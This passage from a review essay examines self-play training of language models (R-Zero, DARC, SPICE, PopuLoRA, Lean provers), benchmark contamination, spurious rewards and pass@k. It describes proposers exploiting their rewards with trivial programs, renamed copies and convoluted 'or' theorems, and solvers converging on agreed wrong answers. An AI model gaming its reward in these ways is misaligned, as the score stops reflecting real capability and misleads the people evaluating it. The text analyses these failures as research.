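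Neither trend was consistent. The questions in round 3 were harder than earlier ones, those in round 4 were easier for all the solvers, and those in round 5 were harder again. When each solver answered questions from its own round, accuracy averaged about 0.443 and did not move steadily toward 0.5.

Fan and colleagues take this as support for their theorem, but the results also fit other explanations. A set that is easier for every solver isn't evidence of nontransitive cycling, because difficulty could have gone up, down and up again on a single scale. The toy model couldn't produce such evidence, since it has a single scale built in. A chance sample of easy questions would also raise every solver's score, because all the solvers answered the same set. If the round 3 solver had become weaker, a properly working proposer would have made the round 4 questions easier.

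R-Zero's target for the proposer is 50% agreement with the majority answer, not 50% accuracy, so the average of 0.443 doesn't show that the proposer missed it. Suppose half of the answers to each question match the majority, the majority is right on 70% of the questions, and a fifth of the answers to the other 30% are right. Accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.41, even though the proposer has met its target exactly.

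The uneven scores of successive solvers are more worrying. If the unevenness persisted in paired comparisons, it would mean that the solver sometimes got worse at a fixed set of problems whose answers come from outside self-play.

### Training the proposer first

DARC avoids the moving target by training the proposer before the solver.

1. The proposer receives a document and a target success rate of 80%, 50% or 20%, and writes a question.
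2. A fixed copy of the untrained model attempts the question. The proposer earns 1 minus the gap between the actual success rate and the target. If another language model judges that the question is not based on the document, the proposer earns −1.
3. After this training, the proposer stays frozen and writes up to 60,000 questions. The solver works through them from easy to hard.
4. A copy of the current solver reads the document and answers each question eight times. Its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, provided that at least 30% of the answers agree. The solver sees only the question and earns 1 for matching the label.

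The proposer's target no longer depends on the changing solver, so the reversal in the theorem can't occur. But the questions no longer adapt to the solver either, which makes DARC closer to a planned curriculum than to a self-play loop. The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | SPICE | DARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.9 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
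| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.9 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 24.6 | 35.2 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

DARC scored an average of 10.9 points higher than the untrained models. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it slightly outperformed General-Reasoner, which scored 56.0 after training on about 230,000 examples with human supervision.

DARC's lead over R-Zero is weak evidence for separating the roles, because DARC also uses documents and R-Zero does not. When Fan and colleagues simply trained the 4-billion-parameter model to predict the text of the same documents, its mathematics average rose from 53.1 to 62.9, above R-Zero's 61.1. They also took R-Zero's scores from another paper.

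SPICE is a fairer comparison because it also uses documents, its proposer still adapts to the solver, and Fan and colleagues ran it themselves with DARC's prompts and documents. DARC leads SPICE by 2.0 to 2.4 points, and part of that lead may come from the different way DARC produces answers.

Removing individual parts of DARC made little difference. The solver's mathematics average was 66.7 with the full method, 65.5 with an ordinary Qwen3-4B model as the proposer, 65.3 with training only on easy questions, and 65.0 with questions labelled without the documents. None of these experiments restored the proposer's adaptation to the solver, so they do not isolate the effect that the theorem describes.

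The questions' difficulty carried over from one solver to another. Every solver that Fan and colleagues tested scored highest on the easy questions and lowest on the hard ones. Questions written for the 4-billion-parameter model also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 63.3 to 70.9, compared with 71.1 for questions from a proposer trained with the larger model.

### Checkpoints that drift together

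The main weakness of a cross-checkpoint matrix is that all the solvers and problems come from the same run. They can drift together, so the table can be perfectly ordered without any improvement outside the loop. Suppose the proposer writes programs with ever longer chains of arbitrary operations, and the solver learns to follow them. Later problems are harder for every solver, later solvers do better on every set, and the formula fits every cell. If such programs make up 2% of an outside test, improving from 50% to 95% on them raises the total score by only 0.9 points.

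The solver could even get worse at everything else. In the R-Zero run by Li, Huang and colleagues, a few types of question came to dominate. The solver peaked in round 3, and after ten rounds its average on seven mathematics tests was 11.57 points below the untrained model's. A matrix made from the late questions would mostly measure those few types and could look orderly while the solver was losing other skills.

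Rising question difficulty doesn't guarantee gains on outside tests either. In the table from Huang and colleagues, the questions became harder over three rounds. *D²Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round rerun of R-Zero in which the 4-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests rose from 43.9 before training to 47.2 after the first round, then fell to 46.9 after the third. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 47.2 to 51.9, then fell to 50.4. The difficulty measurements and these test scores come from separate runs, so they do not prove that difficulty rose without any benefit in either run.

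A column for a fixed outside test would reveal this kind of drift. A row for a solver from an unrelated run would help show whether the run's own solvers have specialised in the proposer's habits. They probably have if they solve the run's late problems much more often than an outside solver of similar general ability does.

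## Controlled experiments: changing the filter, the reward and the number of models

A cross-checkpoint matrix can show that the problems in a run have drifted, but not which part of the loop caused the drift. To find the cause, researchers repeat a run with one part changed, such as the data gate, the proposer's reward or the number of models.

### Seven combinations of gate and reward

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, in both roles, on predicting the output of Python programs. They varied three settings.

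- **The data gate.** When the gate is on, it admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, it admits every response that follows the required format.
- **The solver's reward.** The solver earns either 1 for matching Python's output or the share of its sixteen answers that agree. With the agreement reward, an answer that appears twelve times earns 0.75, whether or not it is right.
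- **The proposer's reward.** The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's accuracy. Accuracy means agreement either with Python's output or with the output that the proposer itself claimed.

They repeated the experiment in a simplified language with fifteen operations on whole numbers. For example, MAX(ADD(x, 3), y) gives 5 when x is 2 and y is 4. Every valid expression has exactly one result, and the language was new to the model. The table shows the accuracy on test problems after training.

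| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python | Simplified language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Claimed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
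| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the outcome depended on the gate. With the gate on, a solver that never received the correct answers performed almost as well as one that received them. All four runs without the gate collapsed, and their performance also collapsed on tests of predicting inputs and writing code.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate ensures stability and that no reward can ensure it without one. The second conclusion does not hold in the simplified language, where solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting level without a gate. Each score in that language comes from 150 problems and has a standard error of about four points. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are therefore clear, but the gains with the gate on could be partly due to chance.

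The difference between the languages suggests two causes of collapse. The agreement reward caused collapse in both languages. In Python, the ungated proposer also wrote programs without a fixed output, for example because the result depended on a random ordering. Rewards for such programs carry little information, which would explain why the solver stopped learning, but not fully why its accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero.

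### Agreement without correctness

Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy. The gap is 1 when all sixteen answers agree and are wrong. It reached almost 1 within about 200 steps in both ungated Python runs with the agreement reward, but stayed low with the gate on.

A solver can maximise agreement by giving the same answer every time, which is easier than working out the right one. Once all the answers agree, they earn the same reward and the solver stops learning, so this collapse is stable. Wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves in a similar way, but this collapse affects the whole solver.

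Basing the proposer's reward on true outputs did not prevent the collapse. In Python, the collapse came sooner than with a proposer that used its own claimed outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that a proposer rewarded on true outputs writes cleaner programs, which makes the solver's answers converge more easily. The agreement reward then strengthens whatever answer they converge on.

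The evidence for this explanation is weak. Both runs ended near zero and differed only in how fast they got there, and no experiment varied how clean the programs were. In the simplified language, the run with the true-output proposer ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. The safer conclusion is that using correct answers in the proposer's reward does not protect a solver rewarded for agreement.

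### A gate that leaks

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested filters that let through a fixed share of failing programs. In these tests, both roles worked without true outputs, as they did in the third and last runs in the table.

With a 5% leak, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy on output prediction fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but dropped to 0.004 with a 40% leak. The training gap was therefore a warning sign at leak rates well below the one at which test accuracy collapsed.

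A mixed score, which averaged output prediction with other, easier problems, hid the collapse. With a 40% leak it was 0.329, which looked normal only in comparison with the untrained model's 0.313. With a strict gate it reached 0.619, so the leak had removed about 95% of the gain. Scoring each type of problem separately would reveal such a failure, as would comparing the run with a healthy one.

The 5% and 40% thresholds may not apply to other systems, because the share of faulty programs in the training data depends on how often the proposer's programs fail as well as on the leak rate. If half of the programs fail, about 5% of the admitted programs are faulty at a 5% leak rate, and 29% at a 40% leak rate. If nine in ten fail, those shares rise to 31% and 78%.

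Another run used a strict gate for 150 steps and then a 5% leak. It kept pace with the strictly gated run until step 400, but by step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strictly gated run. This is puzzling because a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm. Either a late leak does more harm or results vary a lot between runs, and repeated runs would be needed to tell which.

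A strict gate prevented collapse but not saturation. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps while new problems kept arriving, then more slowly from old ones until about step 440, when it stopped improving. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training data. Loosening the gate did not help, because the proposer was producing too few valid problems at a suitable difficulty.

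### A guide for theorem proving

A gate can check that a problem is valid but not that it is worth solving, so Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the guide, to judge whether it is. They worked in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and tried to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems. All three roles started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs.

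1. For each target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer sees the target and writes a simpler, related theorem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide, which stays frozen, rates each new theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also notes whether the theorem has unnecessary assumptions.
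4. The proposer earns the guide's score multiplied by 1 minus the solve rate. It earns nothing for theorems that the solver never proves or that are among the easiest 30%.
5. The solver trains on correct proofs of problems that it solves no more than half the time.

The guide scores a theorem by adding its relevance, 2 minus its complexity, and 1 if it has no unnecessary assumptions. The score is 0 if the total is negative or the complexity is 3 or 4. A theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no unnecessary assumptions scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. The proposer earns 0 for a theorem that joins several unrelated claims with "or". Without the guide, the proposer would earn 0.875 for that theorem if the solver proved it once in eight attempts, compared with 0.75 for the first theorem.

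Bailey and colleagues compared the full method with three reduced versions and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

| Run | Proposer sees targets | Guide | Proposer trains | Targets proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most |
| No guide | Yes | No | Yes | Slightly fewer |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Fewer again, but more than ordinary training |
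| No targets | No | No | Yes | No more than ordinary training |

Showing the proposer a target mattered most. The "no guide" and "no targets" runs differ only in whether the proposer sees a target, and without one it wrote many difficult theorems that did not help with the targets. When the proposer was frozen, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote and had less useful practice left.

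Without the guide, the proposer drifted toward convoluted statements. Eventually, over 80% of its theorems had an "or" in the conclusion, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and its conclusions were nearly ten times as long as the targets'. The solver had far more theorems to train on than in the full method but proved fewer targets. A likely reason for the drift is that proving "A or B or C" requires proving only one part, so adding parts can make a theorem look difficult while leaving an easy way to prove it.

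This is some of the clearest evidence of proposer drift, because the theorems kept earning reward while adding little. It is weaker evidence on whether a guide can recognise new kinds of bad problem, because Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions after looking for flaws in the theorems from a long trial run, and those instructions specifically penalise "or" clauses. Bailey and colleagues also expect that harder targets will require a guide that learns during training.

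The size of the guide's benefit is uncertain too. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run's progress and estimated the share of targets it would eventually prove. This ceiling was 67.1% for the full method and 65.5% without the guide, a difference of about 53 theorems. When they refitted the full method's curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling varied by about 1.1 points. If the other curve is equally uncertain, the uncertainty in the difference is about 1.6 points, as large as the difference itself. This does not include variation between repeated runs. The full method also led throughout training, but a lead in a cumulative total tends to persist.

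The solver can also cause a plateau. With a different training rule, called CISPO, its answers to a problem became nearly identical from one attempt to the next. It then solved most problems either every time or never, and the proposer earned no reward in either case. Watson and Pollack described this loss of gradient in coevolution. With CISPO, the full method did no better than training on the targets alone.

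### What a cumulative solve rate misses

The main measure in this experiment counts a target as solved once the solver has proved it in any round. The total can never fall, so it cannot show forgetting. Suppose a solver proves the same 500 algebra theorems in every odd round and the same 500 geometry theorems in every even round, forgetting one subject each time it learns the other. The cumulative total is 1,000 from the second round on, although the solver never proves more than 500 in any one round.

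Repeated attempts alone also raise the total. If an unchanged solver has a 0.1% chance of proving a theorem in one attempt, it has an 80% chance of proving it at least once in 200 rounds of eight attempts. Bailey and colleagues therefore also sampled proofs repeatedly from the untrained model, and their method proved more targets than this sampling did.

They reported a second measure that can fall, the share of targets that the current solver proves in at least one of eight attempts. This share rose steadily, so the solver did not lose more targets than it gained, though it may still have lost the ability to prove some theorems.

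Both measures use theorems the solver trains on, so neither is a held-out probe. A first proof is still a real achievement, because the solver had no earlier proof of that theorem to remember and Lean verified the new one. Measuring how far the skill extends would require a separate set of theorems.

Another comparison favours the full method by design. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 targets unproved, and the full method proved almost 10% of them. The ordinary run necessarily scores zero on these targets, because they are the ones it failed to prove. A second ordinary run would probably have proved some of them too.

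### Rewarding the proposer for helping the solver

*CompassPlay* tests a reward that favors useful problems more directly. The method estimates how learning the solution to a new problem would change the solver's weights, and compares this with the change from learning a set of reference solutions. The proposer's reward ranges from −1, when the two changes point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction.

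One experiment used Absolute Zero's programming tasks and changed only the proposer's reward. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. The table gives average test scores, with the standard deviation over three runs where available.

| Proposer's training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Model before self-play | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None (one run) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
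| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| Comparison with reference solutions | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

Most of the improvement came without training the proposer. The difficulty reward added about two points in coding and nothing in mathematics. The untrained proposer still changed as the solver learned, because the two shared weights.

The new reward's lead of 2.7 points in mathematics is only about one and a half standard errors. The new reward also had access to 32 mathematics problems, while the difficulty reward had access to none. A stronger comparison would give both methods the same problems, for example as extra training data for the solver.

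The same reward produced a new kind of drift in Lean. The proposer saw a theorem the solver had already proved, and its proof served as the reference. Learning a copy of a theorem changes the solver in almost the same way as learning the original, so copying earned a high reward. By round 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for reward were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original reduced copying to below 0.5%. With this correction, the solver proved 2,031 of Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 targets, compared with 2,010 for a plain difficulty reward, which is a small difference given that each result comes from a single run.

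### One self-graded model against a population

In Absolute Zero, one model both writes the problems and determines how difficult they are. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) tested whether separating these roles helps. They trained four proposers and four solvers on Absolute Zero's programming tasks for 200 steps. Each was an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared, frozen Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model. They compared these with a single adapter that played both roles.

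Prioritised fictitious self-play matched each proposer with a solver, and the proposer's reward depended on that solver's failures. Every ten steps, a form of population-based training replaced the weakest quarter of each group with altered copies or combinations of stronger adapters.

The single adapter soon solved nearly all its own problems. Its programs became shorter, less nested and less varied in their possible paths, and used fewer variables. Creus Castanyer and colleagues show one from step 100 that multiplies its input by three, but they picked it as the most trivial program at that step, so the general decline in complexity is better evidence of drift. The population's programs became more complex on all four measures.

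The reward formula can explain why rewarding difficulty led to trivial programs. The proposer earned 1 minus the solve rate for a valid program and −1 for an invalid one. Once the solver gets almost everything right, nearly all valid programs earn close to 0, so avoiding the penalty matters more than adding difficulty, and very simple programs are the safest choice. The experiment did not test this explanation separately.

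The next table gives the solvers' average scores on three coding tests and seven mathematics tests outside the loop.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | All ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.9 | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| One adapter in both roles | 54.5 | 37.1 | 42.3 |
| One proposer and one solver | 57.1 | 40.4 | 45.4 |
| Four proposers and four solvers | 58.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| Eight proposers and eight solvers, after 100 steps | 56.8 | 36.4 | 42.5 |

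One separate pair did as well on average as the population of eight, so most of the gain seems to come from separating the roles. The population did clearly better on LiveCodeBench (recent programming contest problems) and Minerva (mathematics and science). On LiveCodeBench, its solvers scored 27.4, compared with 17.3 for the single pair's solver and 16.5 for the adapter that played both roles. On Minerva, the scores were 30.5, 22.8 and 23.3. On the other eight tests, the single pair's solver averaged about two points more than the population's solvers.

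The population's advantage over the single adapter is also less certain than it looks from the averages. The paper reports a standard deviation of 3.2 points for the single adapter's overall score, which is as large as the gap. The scores in the main text also differ from those in the detailed table. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the main text gives the population 11.7 and the single adapter 6.7, but the detailed table gives the population's solvers 5.8 and the single adapter 8.3. The solvers also score slightly lower than the single adapter on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

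Creus Castanyer and colleagues matched the computing effort per adapter, so the population of eight made eight times as many updates in total as the single adapter, and the single pair made twice as many. Because the adapters shared the frozen model, the population of eight ran for only 80 hours, compared with 61 for the single adapter. Training the single adapter for longer would show whether it needed more computation, but its early plateau makes a large improvement seem unlikely.

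### Oscillating solve rates

In the population, the solvers' success rates rose and fell repeatedly. Creus Castanyer and colleagues interpret this as an arms race, in which the proposers write harder problems, the solvers catch up, and the proposers then write even harder ones.

Cycling would produce the same pattern. If the proposers rotate through a few types of problem and solvers forget each type in between, the solvers' success rate falls at every switch and recovers with practice.

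The training schedule can also cause oscillation. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, the solver's reward dropped whenever new questions arrived. In the population, the pairings changed and new adapters replaced weak ones every ten steps. In separate tests, new adapters needed ten to twenty steps of training to recover their parents' performance. Some of the population's oscillation may therefore come from these replacements rather than from competition between the two roles.

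The solvers' final held-out scores were well above the untrained model's, which makes pure cycling unlikely. However, these scores do not show when the gains occurred. The solvers could have improved early and then cycled for the rest of the run. The single pair oscillated less and reached almost the same average score, so strong oscillation does not seem necessary for progress.

The other evidence is ambiguous. More complex programs may be better practice, but the Lean theorems also became more complex as they became less useful. The population kept producing new kinds of program, as measured on a grid of 4,096 combinations of the complexity measures, and this is evidence against a return to old problems. But its coverage is hard to compare with the single adapter's, because four proposers write more programs than one and the paper calculates the single adapter's coverage differently.

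A cross-checkpoint matrix would be a better test, but the published comparisons match proposers and solvers only from the same moment in training.

### Which way the problems drift

| Loop | What earned the proposer reward | What it came to write |
|---|---|---|
| Python without a gate | Any program on which the solver failed | Programs without a fixed output |
| Lean without a guide | Theorems that the solver proved only rarely | Long statements joined by "or" |
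| One adapter in both roles | Difficulty, with a penalty for invalid programs | Trivial programs |
| Lean with a comparison to a visible theorem | Theorems that affected the solver like the original | Renamed copies |

The direction of drift depends on the whole reward scheme, not just on how it measures difficulty. The Lean proposer and the single adapter had almost the same difficulty formula, 1 minus the solve rate, with zero reward for unsolved problems. Yet the Lean proposer drifted toward convoluted problems and the single adapter toward trivial ones. One likely reason is that the Lean method rescaled rewards within each batch, so the hardest provable theorem always earned the most, while the single adapter could lose more from an invalid program than it could gain from a slightly harder one. The two experiments also differed in subject, starting model and whether the roles shared weights,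 so comparing them does not isolate the cause.

Measuring complexity is therefore a poor general way to detect drift. It would reveal the slide toward trivial programs, but it could make the long Lean statements look like progress.

### Anchoring the loop in documents or human examples

SPICE also limits drift by having the proposer take its questions and answers from documents outside the loop. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the average test score reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without. The documents supplied both new subjects and more reliable answers, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. Freezing the proposer also slowed the solver's progress.

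Liu and colleagues then kept the documents and changed only the proposer's reward. Their own reward is highest when the solver gets four of its eight answers right. If only one is right, their reward is 0.37, while Absolute Zero's formula gives 0.875.

| Proposer's reward | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Absolute Zero: 1 minus the solve rate | 40.7 |
| 1 for any question solved sometimes but not always | 41.4 |
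| R-Zero: even split around the most common answer | 43.6 |
| SPICE: half of the answers correct | 44.9 |

Rewards that peak at a balanced success rate did better than one that favours the hardest solvable questions. The difference between the last two is small, and the comparison does not include repeated runs. When the data come from documents, the reward still affects how much the solver learns, although a good gate may prevent collapse. This qualifies Pu and colleagues' emphasis on the gate.

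*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* uses human examples instead. Its method, R-Few, draws on 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples). The proposer receives up to five of these examples before writing a question, and the solver also trains on the examples. The table shows the average over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

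| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | R-Few, 1% | R-Few, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.9 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 56.7 |

R-Few's questions kept a stable length and variety. In R-Zero, variety in wording fell by almost half in the first 50 steps and recovered only as the questions became much longer. This suggests that the human examples steadied the proposer. We don't know how much of the improvement in scores came from the steadier proposer, because the solver also learned from the examples directly. Training one solver only on the examples, and another only on questions written with their help, would separate the two effects.

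## Held-out tests: what benchmark gains show

Most self-play papers support their main claim with higher scores on public benchmarks. For example, *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions with a search engine. The model's total score on seven tests rose from 68.4 to 250.0, compared with 246.6 for the best rival self-play method. The rise from 68.4 is far too large to be chance, but part of it may come from learning the answer format. The tests accept only exact matches with the reference answer, and the instruction-tuned version of the model scored 166.6 before any self-play.

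The 3.4-point lead over the rival is much weaker evidence. It comes entirely from Bamboogle, a 125-question test on which the new method got seven more answers right. The rival was 2.2 points ahead on the other six tests combined. The new method had larger leads on two other models, 10.9 and 5.4 points.

### Taking a gain apart

A higher score can come from new ability, better answer formatting, more reliable use of an existing ability, leaked test questions, or using the test itself to choose the best checkpoint. Suppose a model scores 40% on a public mathematics test before self-play, and its best checkpoint scores 60%. The controls below divide the 20-point gain among these causes, and all the figures are invented.

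1. The researcher chooses the checkpoint on a separate validation set and then runs the test once. The trained model scores 58%, so 2 points came from picking a lucky checkpoint.
2. The untrained model gets a prompt that suits it, a few worked examples, and a marking program that accepts any reasonable way of writing the answer. It scores 49%, so 9 points came from learning the expected format.
3. Both models attempt new questions of the same type and difficulty. The untrained model scores 43% and the trained one 48%. The gain has shrunk from 9 points to 5, so 4 points depended on leaked questions. Self-play need not have added these questions. It can also make a model better at recalling questions from its original training data.
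4. Both models make hundreds of attempts at each new question. If the untrained model eventually solves as many as the trained one, the last 5 points reflect more reliable use of existing ability. If the trained model solves more, some of the gain is probably new ability.

Reporting only the best checkpoint inflates scores most on small tests. If ten checkpoints each have a 20% chance of solving each of 30 questions, the best of them will score 32% on average, a 12-point gain due to luck alone.

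### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how much a score can rise without useful feedback. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
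| The most common answer, using only questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The second reward resembles R-Zero's pseudo-labels. Training only on wrong pseudo-labels reduced the gain by just three points, so a self-play run on this model could look successful even if the model learned nothing from its labels. Repeating the run with random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on the labels.

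The useless rewards mostly failed on models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. They also did much less for Qwen on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the training data of all the models tested. Correct rewards did clearly better there, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a limit on how far one update can move the model. Random rewards push each choice up as often as down, so they should cancel out. But once a token's probability has changed by more than, say, 20%, the algorithm ignores rewards that would push it further, which leaves a pull back toward the old probability.

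For a token with an old probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the upward and downward pulls balance. For a token at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so only the upward pull remains, and choices that were already likely become more likely.

This model often writes Python code in its answers without running it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. At those accuracies, raising the share to 90% would have added only about 8 points, so other changes must account for much of the gain.

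### Prompts and untrained baselines

Some of those changes may not need training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same untrained models. Most of the papers reported baselines that were far too low, and in several, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did in a proper evaluation. Likely causes include unsuitable prompts, poor answer extraction and the wrong sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Some of the official results used worked examples in the prompt while the papers' own tests did not, so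 not every comparison is exact. But a method meant to improve reasoning should at least improve results more than adding a few examples to the prompt does.

### Evidence of leaked questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested directly for leaks by giving models the first 60% of each question and checking whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word.

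| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions. It could complete questions from older tests but not from newer ones, which is strong evidence that the older ones were in its training data. Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3, the family used in many of the self-play experiments described so far.

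Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked, with 5 or 10 steps each. Rewards for accurate answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its average reward eventually exceeded the untrained model's best result in 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that the gains from useless rewards on MATH-500 come from recalling leaked questions.

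The experiment shows that useless rewards don't help with every task, but it doesn't fully establish the cause. The arithmetic problems are new, but they also differ from MATH-500 in subject, and writing code or recalling standard methods may help more with competition problems. Wu and colleagues also found that the standard chat template lowered the untrained model's MATH-500 score. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model had without the template.

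Later papers continue the dispute. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues from an analysis of Qwen's internal layers that useless rewards cause the model to retrieve stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that with random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, which suggests that such training can strengthen behaviour the prompt already elicits. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three explanations (clipping, leaked questions and the strength of the starting model) and considers the matter open.

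These three explanations are partly compatible, because a memorised answer is also one the model is already likely to give. Under all of them, a large gain on an old test can occur without the model learning anything new from the rewards. For judging self-play, this matters more than which explanation is correct.

### What pass@k measures

Pass@1 is the average chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and pass@k is the average chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 10%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

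| | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 64% | 91% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is better with one attempt but worse with many, because training made it more reliable on one problem but left it unable to solve the other. This pattern is often called sharpening. If training extends what a model can solve, its pass@k should stay higher than the untrained model's even when k is large.

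Researchers usually estimate pass@k from more than k attempts. If c of n attempts are correct, the estimate for one problem is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

A high pass@k may also reflect lucky guesses. A model with a 1% chance of guessing the answer on each attempt has a 92% chance of guessing it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@k is therefore more trustworthy for programs and formal proofs than for questions with a short numerical answer, unless someone also checks the reasoning.

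### Pass@k and entropy in self-play

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compared 3- and 7-billion-parameter models trained with Absolute Zero to the Qwen2.5-Coder models they started from. On programming and mathematics tests, self-play raised pass@k when k was small. The starting models did better when k was large, but that difference was not statistically significant. The results therefore give no sign that self-play expanded the range of problems the models could solve, and they don't establish that it narrowed that range.

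Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play cannot, in principle, go beyond the untrained model. In their proof, an update only reweights answers the model has sampled, so an answer with zero probability is never sampled and can never become more likely. But *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so the practical question is what it can solve with limited computation.

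A second version of the argument covers answers that are merely very unlikely. It limits how much their total probability can grow in one update, but growth compounds over many updates. At 5% per update, the probability would be about 17,000 times higher after 200 updates. The proof also treats each question separately, whereas updating a neural network on one question changes its answers to others, which is how training can improve performance on a held-out test.

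The experiments also tracked entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Low entropy means repeated attempts tend to be alike. Entropy fell during self-play, though it stayed higher when the model was writing problems than when it was solving them. It also stayed higher in a run where the 3-billion-parameter model was not updated for its work as proposer. Chae and colleagues suggest that updating both roles doubles the pressure on the shared model, but they did not test this separately.

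Higher entropy leaves more room to explore, but it is not itself progress. In SPICE, freezing the proposer slowed the solver's improvement, so a frozen proposer may preserve variety while supplying less useful problems. Researchers need held-out scores as well as entropy to tell which effect is stronger.

In Absolute Zero, later problems were harder. Chae and colleagues gave the trained and untrained 7-billion-parameter models 800 questions from different points in the run, with eight attempts at each. They also changed the proposer's reward to favour a 50% solve rate. This lowered final validation accuracy by 2%, but a similar change in SPICE raised the average test score. The best reward may depend on the system, or one of these differences may be due to chance.

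### Whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve

Recent evidence from other reinforcement learning is mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning "sharpens" what a model can do and does not expand it. In that paper, training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The decline is weak support for such a general conclusion, because losing one problem out of 30, or two out of 60, would produce the same figures.

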